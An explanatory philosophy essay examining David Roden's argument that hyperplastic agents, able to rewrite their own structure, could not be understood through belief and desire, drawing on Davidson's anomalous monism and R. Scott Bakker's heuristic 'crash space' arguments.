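# Could agents that rewrite their own structure be understood in terms of belief and desire?

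## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), the British philosopher David Roden defines a hyperplastic agent as one that can alter any part of its own physical or functional structure, as finely as it likes, while remaining an agent that can make further changes. No such agent exists. Roden works on what he calls speculative posthumanism, the thesis that human technology could give rise to powerful nonhuman agents, and he uses hyperplastic agents to test how strange those nonhuman agents might be.

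Humans are what Roden calls merely plastic. They change their minds mostly through experience and argument, and sometimes with drugs or surgery, but their basic design stays fairly constant. Suppose someone associates the taste of milk with unpleasant memories and wants to be rid of them. A human might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy. A hyperplastic agent would find the groups of neurons and the pathways in its brain that produce the association and unlink them, so that remembering milk no longer brought back the unpleasant memories. It could treat any other belief, memory or value in the same way. (Roden uses "brain" broadly, for whatever systems, biological or not, do the agent's thinking and perceiving and control its behaviour.)

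Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argues that goal-seeking machines will tend to model their own workings and improve themselves, inspired Roden's idea of the hyperplastic agent. Part of his later argument predates that agent. Roden's *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010) describes an "instrumental elimination" of human minds, but it concerns people who think together in a shared medium of continuously varying images and so lose the language on which talk of beliefs depends. Roden's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2013 web article with "Posthuman Hyperplasticity" and Omohundro's drives in its title. The hyperplastic agent then appears in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014, pages 100 to 103) and in a short 2015 paper, to which he later sent readers for more detail. Roden restated the idea in *On Reason and Spectral Machines* (2017), a chapter on Robert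 Brandom, an American philosopher who explains meaning through social norms, and most recently in *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018), an article on posthumanism and deconstruction.

The 2015 and 2017 versions require that the agent can alter itself without losing its agency, while the 2018 version requires only that it keep its hyperplasticity. The earlier wording rules out the objection that a hyperplastic agent might edit itself into something that is not an agent, so critics can object only that hyperplastic agents are impossible. The 2018 wording allows the first objection again. Neither version makes the agent indestructible, since Roden supposes that it will choose alterations that do not kill it or remove its ability to make more. In the later article, Roden also calls hyperplasticity "an ideal limit" and allows that perhaps nothing in a world like ours comes near it.

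The question is whether a hyperplastic agent, one that can rewrite its own structure, could describe itself in terms of belief and desire and use that description to predict what it will think and do after its next alteration. If it could not, a
further question is whether the same obstacle would stop other people from understanding the agent. Roden answers that the agent could not, because there is no reliable way to infer the psychological result of a physical alteration, and that outsiders would be no better placed.

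Roden's conclusion is about the usefulness of the intentional idiom, the vocabulary of belief, desire, intention and meaning. This idiom could be logically coherent and serve humans well, and still be of no use to a hyperplastic agent or to anyone who had to deal with one. His conclusion therefore does not depend on the view, held by some philosophers, most notably Paul and Patricia Churchland, that everyday psychology is a false theory which neuroscience may one day replace. He also leaves open that such an agent could be understood in some other way. In the chapter on Brandom, he writes that failing to be interpretable in this idiom is not the same as being uninterpretable "tout court".

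### Explaining people by their reasons

Maria leaves a party at half past ten because she wants to sleep in her own bed and believes that the last train goes at eleven. This desire and this belief are *propositional attitudes*, which are states of believing, wanting, fearing or intending that something be the case. The attitude and its object can vary independently. For example, Maria can believe, fear or hope that the train has gone.

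Most people constantly explain and predict one another's behavior in this way, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. It also lets them guess what would have happened in different circumstances. If Maria had learned at ten that the trains ran until two, she would probably have stayed. It also shows why leaving was sensible, given what she wanted and believed.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, on whose work Roden's argument draws, held that in an explanation by reasons, the attitudes must both make sense of the behaviour and cause it. One of his examples shows that even this is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* recounts it. A mountain climber wants to be rid of the annoying second man on his rope, and believes that jiggling the rope would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands shake, the rope jiggles, and the second man falls.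 The climber's belief and desire caused the movement and would have justified it, in the thin sense in which reasons justify, but the movement happened to him and was not an action. The attitudes have to cause the behaviour in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general terms what the right way is.

Maria's belief about the train explains her leaving only if she also trusts her watch, knows the way to the station, and would not rather pay for a taxi. Each of these attitudes depends on others in turn, and Davidson called this dependence "without limit". It is usually called *holism*, and it means that an attitude explains anything only together with many others.

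### Making sense of a stranger

*Radical interpretation* is Davidson's name for the task of starting with no knowledge of a speaker's meanings, beliefs or other attitudes and working them out from her behaviour and surroundings.

A visitor among people whose language no outsider has learned might notice that whenever rain begins, one woman looks up, says "tashu" and goes indoors. The visitor can see that she holds "tashu" true at those moments, but what she holds true depends on both what the word means and what she believes. If he knew that "tashu" meant rain, he could conclude that she believes it is raining, and he could also reason from her belief to the meaning, but he knows neither.

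He starts by assuming that she is mostly right about the weather. It is raining, so she probably believes that it is, and so "tashu" probably means that it is raining. This is the *principle of charity*. In Davidson's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the interpreter must look for a theory on which the speaker is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter needs this principle because, if he allowed that the woman might be wrong about nearly everything, he would have no grounds for giving her words one meaning rather than another, and then no grounds for saying that she was wrong.

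The woman says "tashu" when water from a hidden garden hose patters on the roof. The visitor may decide that she has made a mistake, or that the word covers any falling water. He chooses the interpretation that makes better sense of everything else she says and does, and he may have to revise it later. Philosophers disagree about how much agreement charity demands. On a strong reading, the interpreter takes the speaker to agree with him as far as possible. Richard Grandy proposed a weaker reading in 1973, on which the interpreter tries only to avoid attributing errors to the speaker that he cannot explain. If the woman has made a mistake, the noise of water on the roof easily explains it. Both readings rule out a completely irrational speaker.

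The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by assuming it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its nature and surroundings. According to Roden, Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs and desires, whatever its internal structure.

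### Anomalous monism

Roden's argument takes its main premise from Davidson's essay "Mental Events" (1970). Davidson there defends three claims that do not seem to fit together:

1. Mental events causally interact with physical events.
2. Where one event causes another, some strict deterministic law covers the two.
3. There are no strict deterministic laws on which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

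A *strict* law has no exceptions, so it doesn't need the qualifier "other things being equal". In an example from Roden, Helen sees blood in the kitchen, and this causes her to believe that Justin was murdered. By the second claim, a strict law covers these two events. But by the third, there are no strict laws about beliefs, so it seems the claims can't all be true.

Davidson kept all three by separating events from descriptions of them. Causation holds between particular events however they are described, but laws are general statements and apply to an event only under some description. Suppose that a bridge collapses and blocks a river, and that the collapse is the most newsworthy event of the day. Then "the most newsworthy event of the day blocked the river" is a true causal statement, but no law connects newsworthiness with blocked rivers. Any law that covers the collapse would be about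 steel, loads and moving water.

The same is true of Helen's belief. A strict law covers her seeing the blood and her coming to believe what she does, but the law describes both events in terms other than belief and murder. Davidson thought only physics could supply those terms, because only physics offers the prospect of a closed and complete system of laws. So Helen's coming to believe has a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. The same goes for every mental event that causes or results from a physical one. This is the *monism* in anomalous monism. It is *anomalous* because no strict law governs these events when they are described as mental.

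Davidson identifies individual mental events with individual physical events, not kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. Helen's coming to believe that Justin was murdered is a physical event in her head, but her brother's coming to believe the same thing may be a quite different kind of physical event. Davidson's argument works from general principles, so it doesn't require anyone to find the event in Helen's brain.

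Manuel de Pinedo objected in 2006 that such an identity can belong to neither the vocabulary of psychology nor that of physics, so it is unclear from what standpoint anyone could assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Related Issues* offers a reply that seems right. People easily identify the day's biggest news with the collapse of a bridge, even though no strict law connects the vocabulary of news with that of bridges either.

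### Why there might be no strict laws of the mind

The third claim matters most for what follows. "Mental Events" approaches it by distinguishing two sorts of rough generalisation. An example of the first is the rule that a pendulum's period depends only on its length. It fails for wide swings and in thick air, but a physicist can repair it by adding terms for amplitude and drag, which belong to the same physical vocabulary as the rule. Davidson calls a generalisation *homonomic* when its exceptions give reason to think that adding conditions stated in its own terms would improve it. An example of the second sort is the rule that people who want to get home leave in time for the last train. It fails when they faint, or when somebody has drugged their drinks. There may be a precise law at work here too, but nobody could state it without moving to a different vocabulary, so Davidson calls this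 sort of generalisation *heteronomic*.

Roden uses "homonomic" and "heteronomic" more loosely than Davidson does. He calls whole theories homonomic when they are closed, and he calls the language of attitudes heteronomic because it is open to other idioms. At one point he suggests that perhaps no theory is "truly heteronomic", though his argument clearly requires "homonomic" there. In Davidson's sense, a heteronomic generalisation may still be reliable, and most practical knowledge consists of such generalisations. Davidson accepts generalisations about the mind that hold other things being equal.

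Davidson argues from holism and charity that *psychophysical* statements, which link the mental with the physical, are always heteronomic. Suppose that neuroscientists announce a strict law: whoever is in brain state P believes that the last train leaves at eleven. They scan Maria at five to eleven and find P. Maria, who badly wants to get home, has just ordered another drink and is telling a friend that there is no hurry. Everything that would ordinarily settle what she believes counts against her having this belief. If the interpreter withdraws the belief, the law has an exception. If he insists on it because of the scan, he is no longer asking what makes sense of Maria, and so in Davidson's view he is no longer ascribing beliefs. Each vocabulary must, in Davidson's phrase, "retain allegiance to its proper source of evidence". For physical states that source is measurement and physical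 theory, while for attitudes it is the whole pattern of a person's reasons, which is never complete and which new evidence can always rearrange.

A reductionist can give the obvious reply that if the law is true, the awkward evening never happens. Either nobody in state P orders the drink, or anyone who does has a further attitude that explains it. Davidson's case shows that two sources of evidence could conflict, but this isn't enough to show that no law could keep them in agreement.

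Neither holism alone nor the indeterminacy of translation closes the gap. Holism is not enough because all systems of measurement are holistic, as Davidson later acknowledged. The indeterminacy of translation is W. V. Quine's thesis that several incompatible schemes of meanings and attitudes can fit all of a person's behaviour equally well, with no fact to decide between them. If so, the physical facts cannot single out one set of beliefs. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a law could still run from a physical state to a disjunction (this set of beliefs, or that one, or that one), or to whatever the rival schemes have in common. Davidson held that there would be no strict laws of the mental even if translation were determinate.

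Jaegwon Kim offered a sharper reconstruction in 1985. Let M1 be the state of believing both that p and that p entails q, and let M2 be the state of believing that q. Kim takes the step from M1 to M2 to be necessary, on the ground that nobody could make sense of a person who had the first and lacked the second. Now suppose that there were strict laws pairing each state with a physical one:

P1 ↔ M1 and P2 ↔ M2.

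If physical terms replace the mental ones, M1 → M2 becomes P1 → P2, a law of physics. But laws of physics are contingent, since the world might have had different ones. So either a necessary principle of reason would explain a contingent law and make it necessary, or the law would explain the principle and make it contingent. Kim concludes that the pairing laws must be rejected.

The derivation does not show which of its assumptions is at fault. Davidson also denies that there are strict laws within psychology, so the fault might equally lie with M1 → M2. People do sometimes fail to draw the simplest conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that it is doubtful whether anyone may swap terms in this way inside claims about what is necessary.

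The claim that there are no strict psychophysical laws has considerable appeal, but there is no agreed proof of it. Roden mentions the reductionist's replies and then assumes, for the sake of argument, that Davidson was right or that somebody could repair his case, rather than trying to prove the claim himself.

### Dependence without laws

Even if no strict law ties the mental to the physical, Davidson thought that the mind still depends on the body. In "Mental Events" he says that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, and he explains the term in two ways: no two events could be alike in every physical respect but differ in some mental respect, and nothing could change mentally without changing physically.

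Supervenience guarantees that a change of belief requires some physical change. It does not guarantee that a given physical change will alter any belief, and it gives no method for working out which belief will result. The wit of a letter depends on its characters in a similar way. Two copies that match character for character must be equally witty, at least for the same readers, so changing the wit requires changing the characters. But many changes to the characters, such as a corrected spelling, leave the wit as it was. Nor does this dependence imply that anyone could write an exceptionless rule, in terms of characters alone, that picks out the witty letters.

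The proviso about readers has a counterpart in Davidson's later work, where he held that what a thought is about depends partly on what caused the thinker to acquire the concepts in it. Two people could be internally identical and still mean different things by "water" because they learned the word from different liquids. Davidson also claimed that if an exact physical duplicate of a living person sprang into being from nothing, it would have no thoughts at all, because it would have no history. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. If Davidson was right, the duplicate and the original differ mentally without any present physical difference, and supervenience holds only if the comparison includes their pasts. An agent could then know its own internal structure perfectly without knowing everything its beliefs depend on.

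Roden later described his argument's assumption as modest: mental life depends on the body's physical state but is neither reducible to it nor "inferable from it". The last phrase goes beyond what Davidson argued for. Supervenience without strict laws rules out exceptionless deductions from brain states to beliefs, but it allows fallible inferences, like the one from Maria's glance at her watch to her plans for the night.

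## Roden's argument that self-altering agents could not be understood through belief and desire

Humans get by on fallible inferences of this sort, but Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent could not rely even on rough guesses about itself, because such guesses depend on regularities that hold only while a creature's design stays much the same. He starts with how such an agent would plan its own alterations, then draws conclusions about prediction and understanding.

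### The Agenda

Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent, one that can alter any part of itself, would not choose its alterations at random. At any given time it would have what he calls an Agenda, a list of what it wants its alterations to achieve besides keeping it alive and hyperplastic.

The list could include almost anything, but Roden is interested in the vocabulary the agent could use to write it. An entry might be psychological, such as "stop resenting my sister" or "care more about strangers", or physical, such as "activity in this group of cells no longer sets off activity in that one".

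Omohundro had already raised a version of this problem. Sierra's *METAPLASTICITY*, an essay on shape-shifting bodies in film and fiction, quotes his remark that a machine must make its objectives clear to itself if later alterations are to serve them. If the objectives are only implicit in a complicated circuit or program, the alterations will probably not preserve them. An Agenda is an explicit list of objectives, but Roden denies that a hyperplastic agent could write one in terms of belief, desire and value.

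His argument for this comes down to seven steps, though he does not number them and leaves step 6 unstated:

1. Any state of the agent that has a psychological description also has a physical one. (From anomalous monism.)
2. For any such state, the agent could make some physical alteration after which the psychological description would no longer be true. (From anomalous monism and the definition of hyperplasticity.)
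3. There are no psychophysical laws, so the agent cannot deduce from the physical description of an alteration what attitudes it will have afterwards. (From anomalous monism.)
4. Rough generalisations from earlier alterations would not be much help, because the agent's design keeps changing. (From the premise of constant change.)
5. So the agent cannot reliably infer the psychological result of an alteration. (From 3 and 4.)
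6. An Agenda has to guide the agent's choice of alterations, so the agent must be able to tell in advance which alterations would satisfy it. (Unstated.)
7. So an Agenda in psychological terms would be no use to the agent. (From 5 and 6.)

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly safe. Davidson's monism is about events, such as Helen's coming to believe that Justin was murdered, and Roden applies it to lasting states, such as her believing it for years afterwards. Step 2 requires only that the belief depend somehow on Helen's physical condition, since some large enough change in that condition would then end it. This could be so even if no single part of her brain is the belief, and a reductionist could agree. Similarly, for any belief a human holds, some brain injury would remove it, but a human cannot cause exactly that injury at will and then carry on as before.

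The agent also learns very little from step 2. It can be sure that some alteration would end its belief that Lima is the capital of Peru, without knowing which alteration would do so.

Roden writes that the unreliability of inferring psychological results from physical alterations "follows simply because there are no psychophysical laws". But an inference can be reliable without a strict law behind it, so step 3 rules out only deduction. The argument also needs to address rough generalisations. Roden goes on to do this, so the argument depends heavily on step 4.

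### Why past experience would not help

Roden calls the hyperplastic agent "protean" and says it cannot assume that generalisations from one phase of its existence will extend into another. A woman who has found that coffee makes her anxious can expect it to do so tomorrow, because her nervous system will be much the same. A hyperplastic agent may once have strengthened a certain pathway and found itself more patient. If it has since rebuilt the systems that the pathway feeds into, it has no good reason to expect doing so again to have the same effect.

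In his 2013 web article on hyperplasticity, Roden imagined artificial intelligences that have excellent models of their own hardware and software and can change how their states relate to one another. He suggested, in a comparison Sierra quotes, that such states "might function like homonyms", with very different meanings in different contexts. The word "gift", for example, means a present in English and poison in German. Similarly, a physical state that amounted to a belief about milk under one design might amount to a belief about something else under the next, or to no belief at all. An agent that remembered only what the state used to mean could therefore misread it.

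The comparison shows how a change of design could make old generalisations worthless, but not that every change would. Roden moves from saying that past generalisations "would not be much help" to saying that the agent can draw "no reliable inferences" from its future physical form to its future psychology. How far the first claim supports the second must depend on how much the agent changes and how often. The definition of hyperplasticity requires only that the agent *can* alter any part of itself. An agent that adjusted one small pathway a year would still be hyperplastic, and its past experience might serve it about as well as a human's does. Step 4 therefore does not follow from the definition alone, because it also needs the premise that the agent changes constantly.

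### What the Agenda would have to contain

Roden concludes that the Agenda "cannot be psychologically expressible". Taken literally, this does not follow from the unreliability of the agent's inferences. A man may want to be braver without knowing whether the army, therapy or fatherhood would make him so. He can express his aim, but he has no way to choose between the means. The same would be true of a hyperplastic agent that wanted to stop resenting its sister.

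Step 6 closes this gap because an Agenda is supposed to select alterations, not just record wishes. An agent that could not tell which alterations would satisfy an entry would get no guidance from it. The conclusion in step 7 is therefore that a psychological Agenda would be useless, not that the agent could not write one. This weaker conclusion is enough for Roden because his thesis is about usefulness.

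Roden says that if hyperplastic agents have Agendas, these must represent states that the agents could reliably infer from facts about their physical constitution. He gives no example of such an Agenda and does not explain why an agent would prefer one pattern of activity in its circuits to another. Humans who have brain surgery care about the physical result because of what they expect it to do for their thoughts and feelings. A hyperplastic agent would need some other basis for its preferences, and whether a system with one would still count as an agent depends on what agency requires.

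### The taste of milk

Roden uses the example of the unpleasant memories to explain hyperplasticity before his argument begins. In the example, the agent unlinks the right neurons and the memories stop coming back. The same case can show where he thinks the agent's reasoning would break down.

Suppose that the memories are of a quarrel with an old friend. The agent has a complete physical map of itself. It knows that tasting milk activates a group of neurons, A, and that a pathway from A activates a second group, B. It can work out that if it cuts the pathway, tasting milk will activate A but not B. This is a physical prediction from physical laws, and anomalous monism gives no reason to doubt it.

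But the agent wants B to be inactive only so that it can taste milk without thinking of the quarrel. To get from the physical prediction to this result, it has to assume that activity in B is its remembering the quarrel, and that this will still be true after the cut. It may have good evidence that this is true now, having noticed that it remembered the quarrel whenever B was active, but that doesn't establish what will happen afterwards. The agent might still believe that there was milk on the table that day, and use that belief to reason from the taste to the quarrel. It might keep the memory and lose only the distress. Or it might forget the quarrel entirely, along with its reason for not trusting the friend.

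If the mental supervenes on the physical, the agent's physical condition after the cut, together with its history, determines which of these happens. Roden argues that even if the agent knows that condition fully in advance, it could not infer the psychological result, because no laws connect the physical description to the psychological one and its experience of earlier designs may not apply to the new one.

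This seems inconsistent with Roden's first description of the case, in which the agent "simply needs to locate" the neurons associated with the memories. Locating them takes the kind of psychophysical knowledge that he goes on to argue the agent lacks. He may be describing the alteration from a human point of view, while the agent itself would have to describe it differently. Or the agent may have altered itself so little that its design is still close to the one in which it learned what B does. Even then, one small cut in an otherwise stable brain seems the easiest case for the agent and the least favourable for Roden. His argument looks much stronger for an agent that has already altered itself many times.

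The example is also an odd fit for Davidson's argument. In Roden's summary, the case against psychophysical laws concerns propositional attitudes, which people ascribe to one another with overall rationality in mind. But the taste of milk triggers the memory of a quarrel without being a reason for it. Davidson's argument might not rule out a regularity linking brain states with such associations, even if it rules out any regularity linking brain states with beliefs. A better example would be an agent that wanted to stop *believing* that its friend had betrayed it, since that belief is based on reasons and supports other beliefs.

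### From planning to prediction

Roden next considers what the agent can expect of itself when it ascribes to itself some belief, b. A human would assume that she will go on believing b until she finds evidence against it. Someone who believes that Lima is the capital of Peru expects to still believe it next week, unless she learns that the government has moved. She might forget it or have a stroke, but this rarely happens, so her assumption is usually right.

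A hyperplastic agent might alter itself tonight for reasons that have nothing to do with Peru, perhaps to improve its sense of direction, and wake up without the belief. No evidence against Lima would have turned up. The agent would not have reconsidered the matter, or even noticed that the belief was at risk. Roden's reasoning continues the earlier list:

8. To predict its future attitudes, the agent would need generalisations such as "I will keep b unless I find evidence against it".
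9. A self-intervention could remove b however good the evidence for it, and the agent cannot tell in advance whether a given one will. (From 2 and 5.)
10. So the agent cannot rely on such generalisations, or use them to predict what it will think and do.

The body of Roden's paper claims that the agent could have no evidence that a self-intervention would leave b in place. The abstract comes close to resting the case on a weaker claim, that a self-intervention "could always" defeat generalisations about future attitudes. The weaker claim is not enough, because a stroke could always defeat the human's generalisation too. The stronger claim requires the earlier conclusion that the agent cannot infer the psychological results of its alterations, so step 9 depends on anomalous monism and on constant change, in the same proportions as step 5. Step 9 also treats "I will keep b" as a forecast, like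 one about somebody else, rather than as a decision.

In his 2018 article, Roden briefly restates both stages of the argument. A hyperplastic agent could never use the physical or functional consequences of altering itself to infer what it would believe or want, and it could not rule out that another alteration would delete some attitude, such as the desire to sail round the world. He omits the failure of past generalisations, and does not need it, because he now assumes that nobody can infer mental life from physical facts at all.

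That makes the argument shorter but harder to believe. If nobody could infer anything about the mind from the body, humans would face the same difficulty as hyperplastic agents. Yet an anaesthetist infers from the dose that her patient will not be thinking for the next hour, and she is nearly always right. Her success is compatible with the 2015 argument, which attributes the agent's difficulty partly to its changing design, because patients do not redesign their own brains.

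Roden's argument also assumes that beliefs are not defined by their causal role. The 2015 paper opens with the anti-reductionist claim that psychology describes rational or normative relations between mental states, as opposed to causal or functional ones. Many philosophers disagree and hold that a belief is whatever state is typically caused by perception and combines with desires to produce action. If they are right, an agent that knew the functional consequences of an alteration would thereby know a great deal about its future beliefs.

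### Other agents, and the loss of the idiom

Roden extends the argument only very briefly to other agents, writing that folk psychology "would be equally impotent" for predicting fellow hyperplastics, and "for the same reason". He adds that humans who encountered hyperplastics could not radically interpret them either, because radical interpretation depends on the principle of charity, which also uses folk-psychological terms. He concludes that "we could not understand them without abandoning the conceptual framework we currently use" for ourselves and one another. He offers no separate argument that an outsider would share the agent's difficulty.

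Roden therefore predicts that if some technological change produced a population of hyperplastic agents, folk psychology, the practice of ascribing propositional attitudes, would die out, at least among that population. He calls this instrumental elimination. Folk psychology could be sound and still be useless for such agents, just as a good street map would be useless in a city whose streets moved every night.

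Anti-reductionism usually protects folk psychology, because if talk of reasons is not an early version of some physical theory, no later physical theory can replace it. Roden clearly intends the irony that this same independence from physics would make talk of reasons useless to an agent that alters itself physically. Suppose instead that the reductionists were right, and that strict laws connected physical states with attitudes in every design the agent might adopt. The agent could then put "stop resenting my sister" on its Agenda and calculate which cells to change. On Roden's account, hyperplastic agents would therefore have more use for folk psychology if reductionism were true than if it were false. The laws would have to be extremely general, though, because laws that held only for human brains would not help an agent that no longer had one.

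Roden says the arrival of hyperplastic agents would "inevitably" lead to this elimination, which is more than his argument supports. Useless capacities can persist for a long time, and the agents might keep the intentional idiom for some purpose other than prediction. He also says the idiom would lose both its predictive utility and its "hermeneutic" utility, meaning its use in making sense of what agents do, but steps 1 to 10 concern only planning and prediction. Maria's wish to sleep in her own bed explains why she left the party, even if nobody could have predicted her leaving. Perhaps hyperplastic agents could still explain their past alterations in this way, and Roden gives no separate argument that they could not.

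### The book, the paper and what Roden concedes

Roden first gave the hyperplastic agent a smaller role in *Posthuman Life*, where he discusses it towards the end of his treatment of "dark phenomenology", his name for aspects of experience that can affect how people feel or act without making them better at describing those aspects. According to the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this treatment is part of a longer argument that no one can set limits in advance on how strange posthuman experience might be. The book's definition of a hyperplastic agent, as Sierra quotes it, matches the 2015 paper's word for word, and both works make the comparison with hours of therapy.

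The paper and the book differ most clearly in how they use Davidson. The paper assumes that Davidson was right about psychophysical laws, while Roden later wrote, in the chapter on Brandom, that the book had defended its view of posthumans partly through a critique of Davidson's work on intentionality. These positions are compatible, because someone could accept what Davidson says about laws and still reject other claims of his, such as that only creatures with language can have beliefs.

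In 2018, Roden described the purpose of imagining a hyperplastic agent, one that can alter any part of its own structure, as "salutary not demonstrative". He wanted to show that human notions of agency may be too narrow to apply far beyond the conditions in which humans evolved. This fits his concession in the same work that hyperplasticity is an ideal limit, which a world like ours may not allow. For him, the interesting question is whether anything could approach that limit. His argument does not answer this question, because he describes only an agent that can alter everything and does not say how much of this ability an agent could have before descriptions in terms of belief and desire began to fail.

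The assumption about Davidson is the larger concession. Roden mentions two replies from the philosopher John Bickle, who defends reductionism. One is that a theory can reduce to another without laws linking their terms. The other is that every scientific theory, not just psychology, resists being stated as a set of generalisations. Roden answers neither. If Bickle is right, an agent might be able to get from physics to psychology without the laws that Davidson ruled out, and step 3 would no longer be an obstacle. Roden does say that philosophers who think implicit norms govern the giving of reasons can reach a result like Davidson's, provided that those norms cannot be reduced to regularities in behaviour. Someone unconvinced by "Mental Events" could therefore still have grounds for accepting step 3.

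## Arguments for the same conclusion that do not depend on Davidson

Two other writers reach conclusions close to Roden's without relying on step 3, the denial of psychophysical laws. R. Scott Bakker, a novelist who also writes about cognitive science, argues that people understand one another by a shortcut that works only while their brains stay much as they are. Paul Churchland argues that folk psychology is a false theory, including when applied to humans. If either is right, a hyperplastic agent might have to give up talk of belief and desire even if "Mental Events" is mistaken.

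### A shortcut that ignores the brain

Anna frowns at a letter, and her husband concludes that it contains bad news. He knows nothing about the nerves that move her brow or the brain activity behind them. He relies on her frown, a cue that usually goes with displeasure in people built like her. Psychologists use the word *heuristic* for a rule that gets good answers from so little information.

In a postscript to his short story *Crash Space* (2015), published in Midwest Studies in Philosophy, Bakker argues that people understand one another's beliefs and desires entirely by heuristics. Human ancestors had no need to know how their brains worked, he writes, so evolution left people blind to their brains and gave them cues to go by. The cues are reliable only while they stay linked both to the brain that uses them and to the brain they are used on. A blog later reposted the postscript as Bakker's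 *Crash Space* (2017), where he defended it against several readers.

Bakker calls this blindness *neglect*. In *From Scripture to Fantasy*, Bakker (2017) illustrates it with a finding from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Patients who look back on a painful medical procedure rate the total pain by its worst and last moments, regardless of how long the procedure lasted. Bakker infers that memory keeps only what helped ancestors to reproduce, and that introspection is probably just as selective. If so, people use shortcuts to understand themselves as well as others.

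He put the argument in numbered form in an online discussion with Roden and others, which *Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* (2015) reproduces. Its target is transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans with technology:

1. Heuristics depend on a stable background that their users take for granted.
2. People understand one another by heuristics.
3. So people's understanding of one another depends on a stable background.
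4. Transhumanism would transform that background.
5. So transhumanism would make people's understanding of one another collapse.

Bakker then explicitly applies this to hyperplasticity. Once agents can alter themselves at will, he says, the relation between cues and the systems behind them becomes "endlessly variable", and the cues become useless. He expects it to become impossible to understand such agents in terms of belief and desire, and sees causal knowledge of the brain as the only alternative.

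This argument does not depend on a premise about laws. Even if a strict law connected some pattern of brain activity with displeasure, Anna's husband could not use it, because he has never seen her brain. If she rewires herself so that she frowns when she is pleased, he will misread her. Bakker therefore gives a separate reason, which Roden's paper lacks, to think that outsiders would have trouble understanding such agents.

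Bakker's argument is weaker when applied to the agent's understanding of itself. Shortcuts break because their users know nothing about the machinery, but a hyperplastic agent must know its own machinery in great detail to alter it. If it could work out its attitudes from that knowledge, it would not need the shortcut. To conclude that the agent could not use the intentional idiom at all, Bakker must also assume that knowledge of the brain does not yield knowledge of beliefs. Davidson and Churchland give different reasons for thinking so. Without such a reason, Bakker's argument supports Roden's claims about outsiders better than his claims about self-prediction.

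### People who can adjust their own feelings

Bakker uses the term *crash space* for a situation in which familiar ways of understanding seem to apply but "cannot seem to get the job done". He thinks that changes to the environment have already produced local crash spaces, such as irrational fears. Changes to people would be worse, because an altered person carries the alteration into every situation. In an example close to Roden's milk drinker, he says that if large numbers of people could wipe painful memories, this apparently harmless ability might even destroy humanity. He admits that nobody can know this in advance, and claims only that any such improvement would somehow cause disruption everywhere.

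The story in "Crash Space" brings together a few people with experimental modifications and someone who has none. The modified characters can control their emotions almost completely at will, turning guilt down and bliss up. But guilt restrains people partly because they cannot switch it off. Someone who turns her guilt down a little will feel less guilty about turning it down further. Likewise, someone who turns down her concern about the future will worry less about what happens if she reduces it again.

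This also makes such people hard for others to understand. Anyone who tells a friend a secret relies on the friend's feeling bad at the thought of repeating it. If she can turn that feeling off, her past loyalty is a poor guide to what she will do next, and her face and voice may give no warning. Suppose she turns off her guilt at nine and betrays the secret at ten. It is hard to say whether she wanted to betray it, since at nine she perhaps wanted only a pleasant evening, and by ten she had no reluctance left to overcome. People normally settle such questions by asking what someone cares about, but what she cares about changed between nine and ten. Bakker says the story is about autonomy and the conflict between technical mastery over oneself and ordinary intuitions about being in charge of oneself.

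Still, the example falls some way short of radical uninterpretability. Her motives have become unstable, but her slide makes sense in terms of belief and desire, because she wanted to feel better, believed that the adjustment would help, and afterwards cared less about the consequences. Her control over her emotions also depends on knowing which alteration will remove guilt and which will produce bliss. Roden argues that hyperplastic agents would lack this kind of knowledge.

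Bakker's earlier thriller *Neuropath* raises the same difficulty. According to the summary in Risingshadow's *Neuropath*, Neil is a neuroscientist who secretly breaks the minds of suspected terrorists for the US government, then breaks down himself and disappears. Roden writes that hyperplasticity, as a route to the posthuman, would be an instance of what the novel's protagonists call the "semantic apocalypse", the point at which science, having removed meaning from the rest of nature, removes persons and moral subjects too. Bakker also used the phrase in the title of a 2008 lecture. In *The Semantic Apocalypse*, the blogger N (2014), who was a respondent at the lecture, writes that Bakker claimed neuroscience threatens meaning and the human subject far more than any literary or cultural theory has.

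Neil Cassidy resembles a hyperplastic agent in that he changes minds by changing brains, but his skill depends on a stability that such an agent would lack. An interrogator who breaks minds this way must know how his interventions will affect his victims' thoughts and feelings. Cassidy can know this because his victims have ordinary human brains, which are similar enough that what he learns from one applies to the next. He would be a much better example of a hyperplastic agent if he kept redesigning his own brain until what he had learned from other people's brains no longer applied to it.

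### Whether people could learn new shortcuts

The main objection to Bakker is that people can relearn shortcuts. If Anna began to frown when pleased, her husband would be puzzled for a few weeks and then adjust. Under step 4, the background would be transformed, but it could become stable again. The collapse in step 5 follows only if people cannot relearn their shortcuts as fast as the background changes.

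Readers of the 2017 reposting made versions of this objection. One described storytelling as an evolved device that lets humans adapt to conditions their ancestors never met. Another argued that if human intuitions do not fit the new conditions, people can change the intuitions, using technology if necessary. Bakker replied that stories are about what people do and why, so whatever disrupts the understanding of reasons will disrupt stories too. He said a crash space is a biological fact, whatever story people tell about it. He also thought that every aid people invent to cope with the problem would probably make it worse.

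Bakker's reply is fair about storytelling, but learning a new cue doesn't require a story. A dog, for example, can learn that its owner now picks up the keys instead of the lead before a walk. Bakker also doesn't show that aids must make matters worse. People who altered themselves might agree to wear a light that came on whenever they were angry, and the light could be a more reliable sign of anger than a frown.

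A better reply comes from Bakker's *Anarcho-ecologies & the Problem of Transhumanism* (2015), which defines an "anarcho-ecology" as an environment too variable for human heuristics to work in at all. Learning a cue takes time because the learner must see it together with what it indicates on several occasions. Suppose it takes a month to learn what a colleague's silence means. If she redesigns herself every ten years, her colleagues will understand her nearly all the time, but if she does so every night, they will never understand her by this method, however clever they are. The agreed warning light would also fail unless she left the circuits behind it unchanged.

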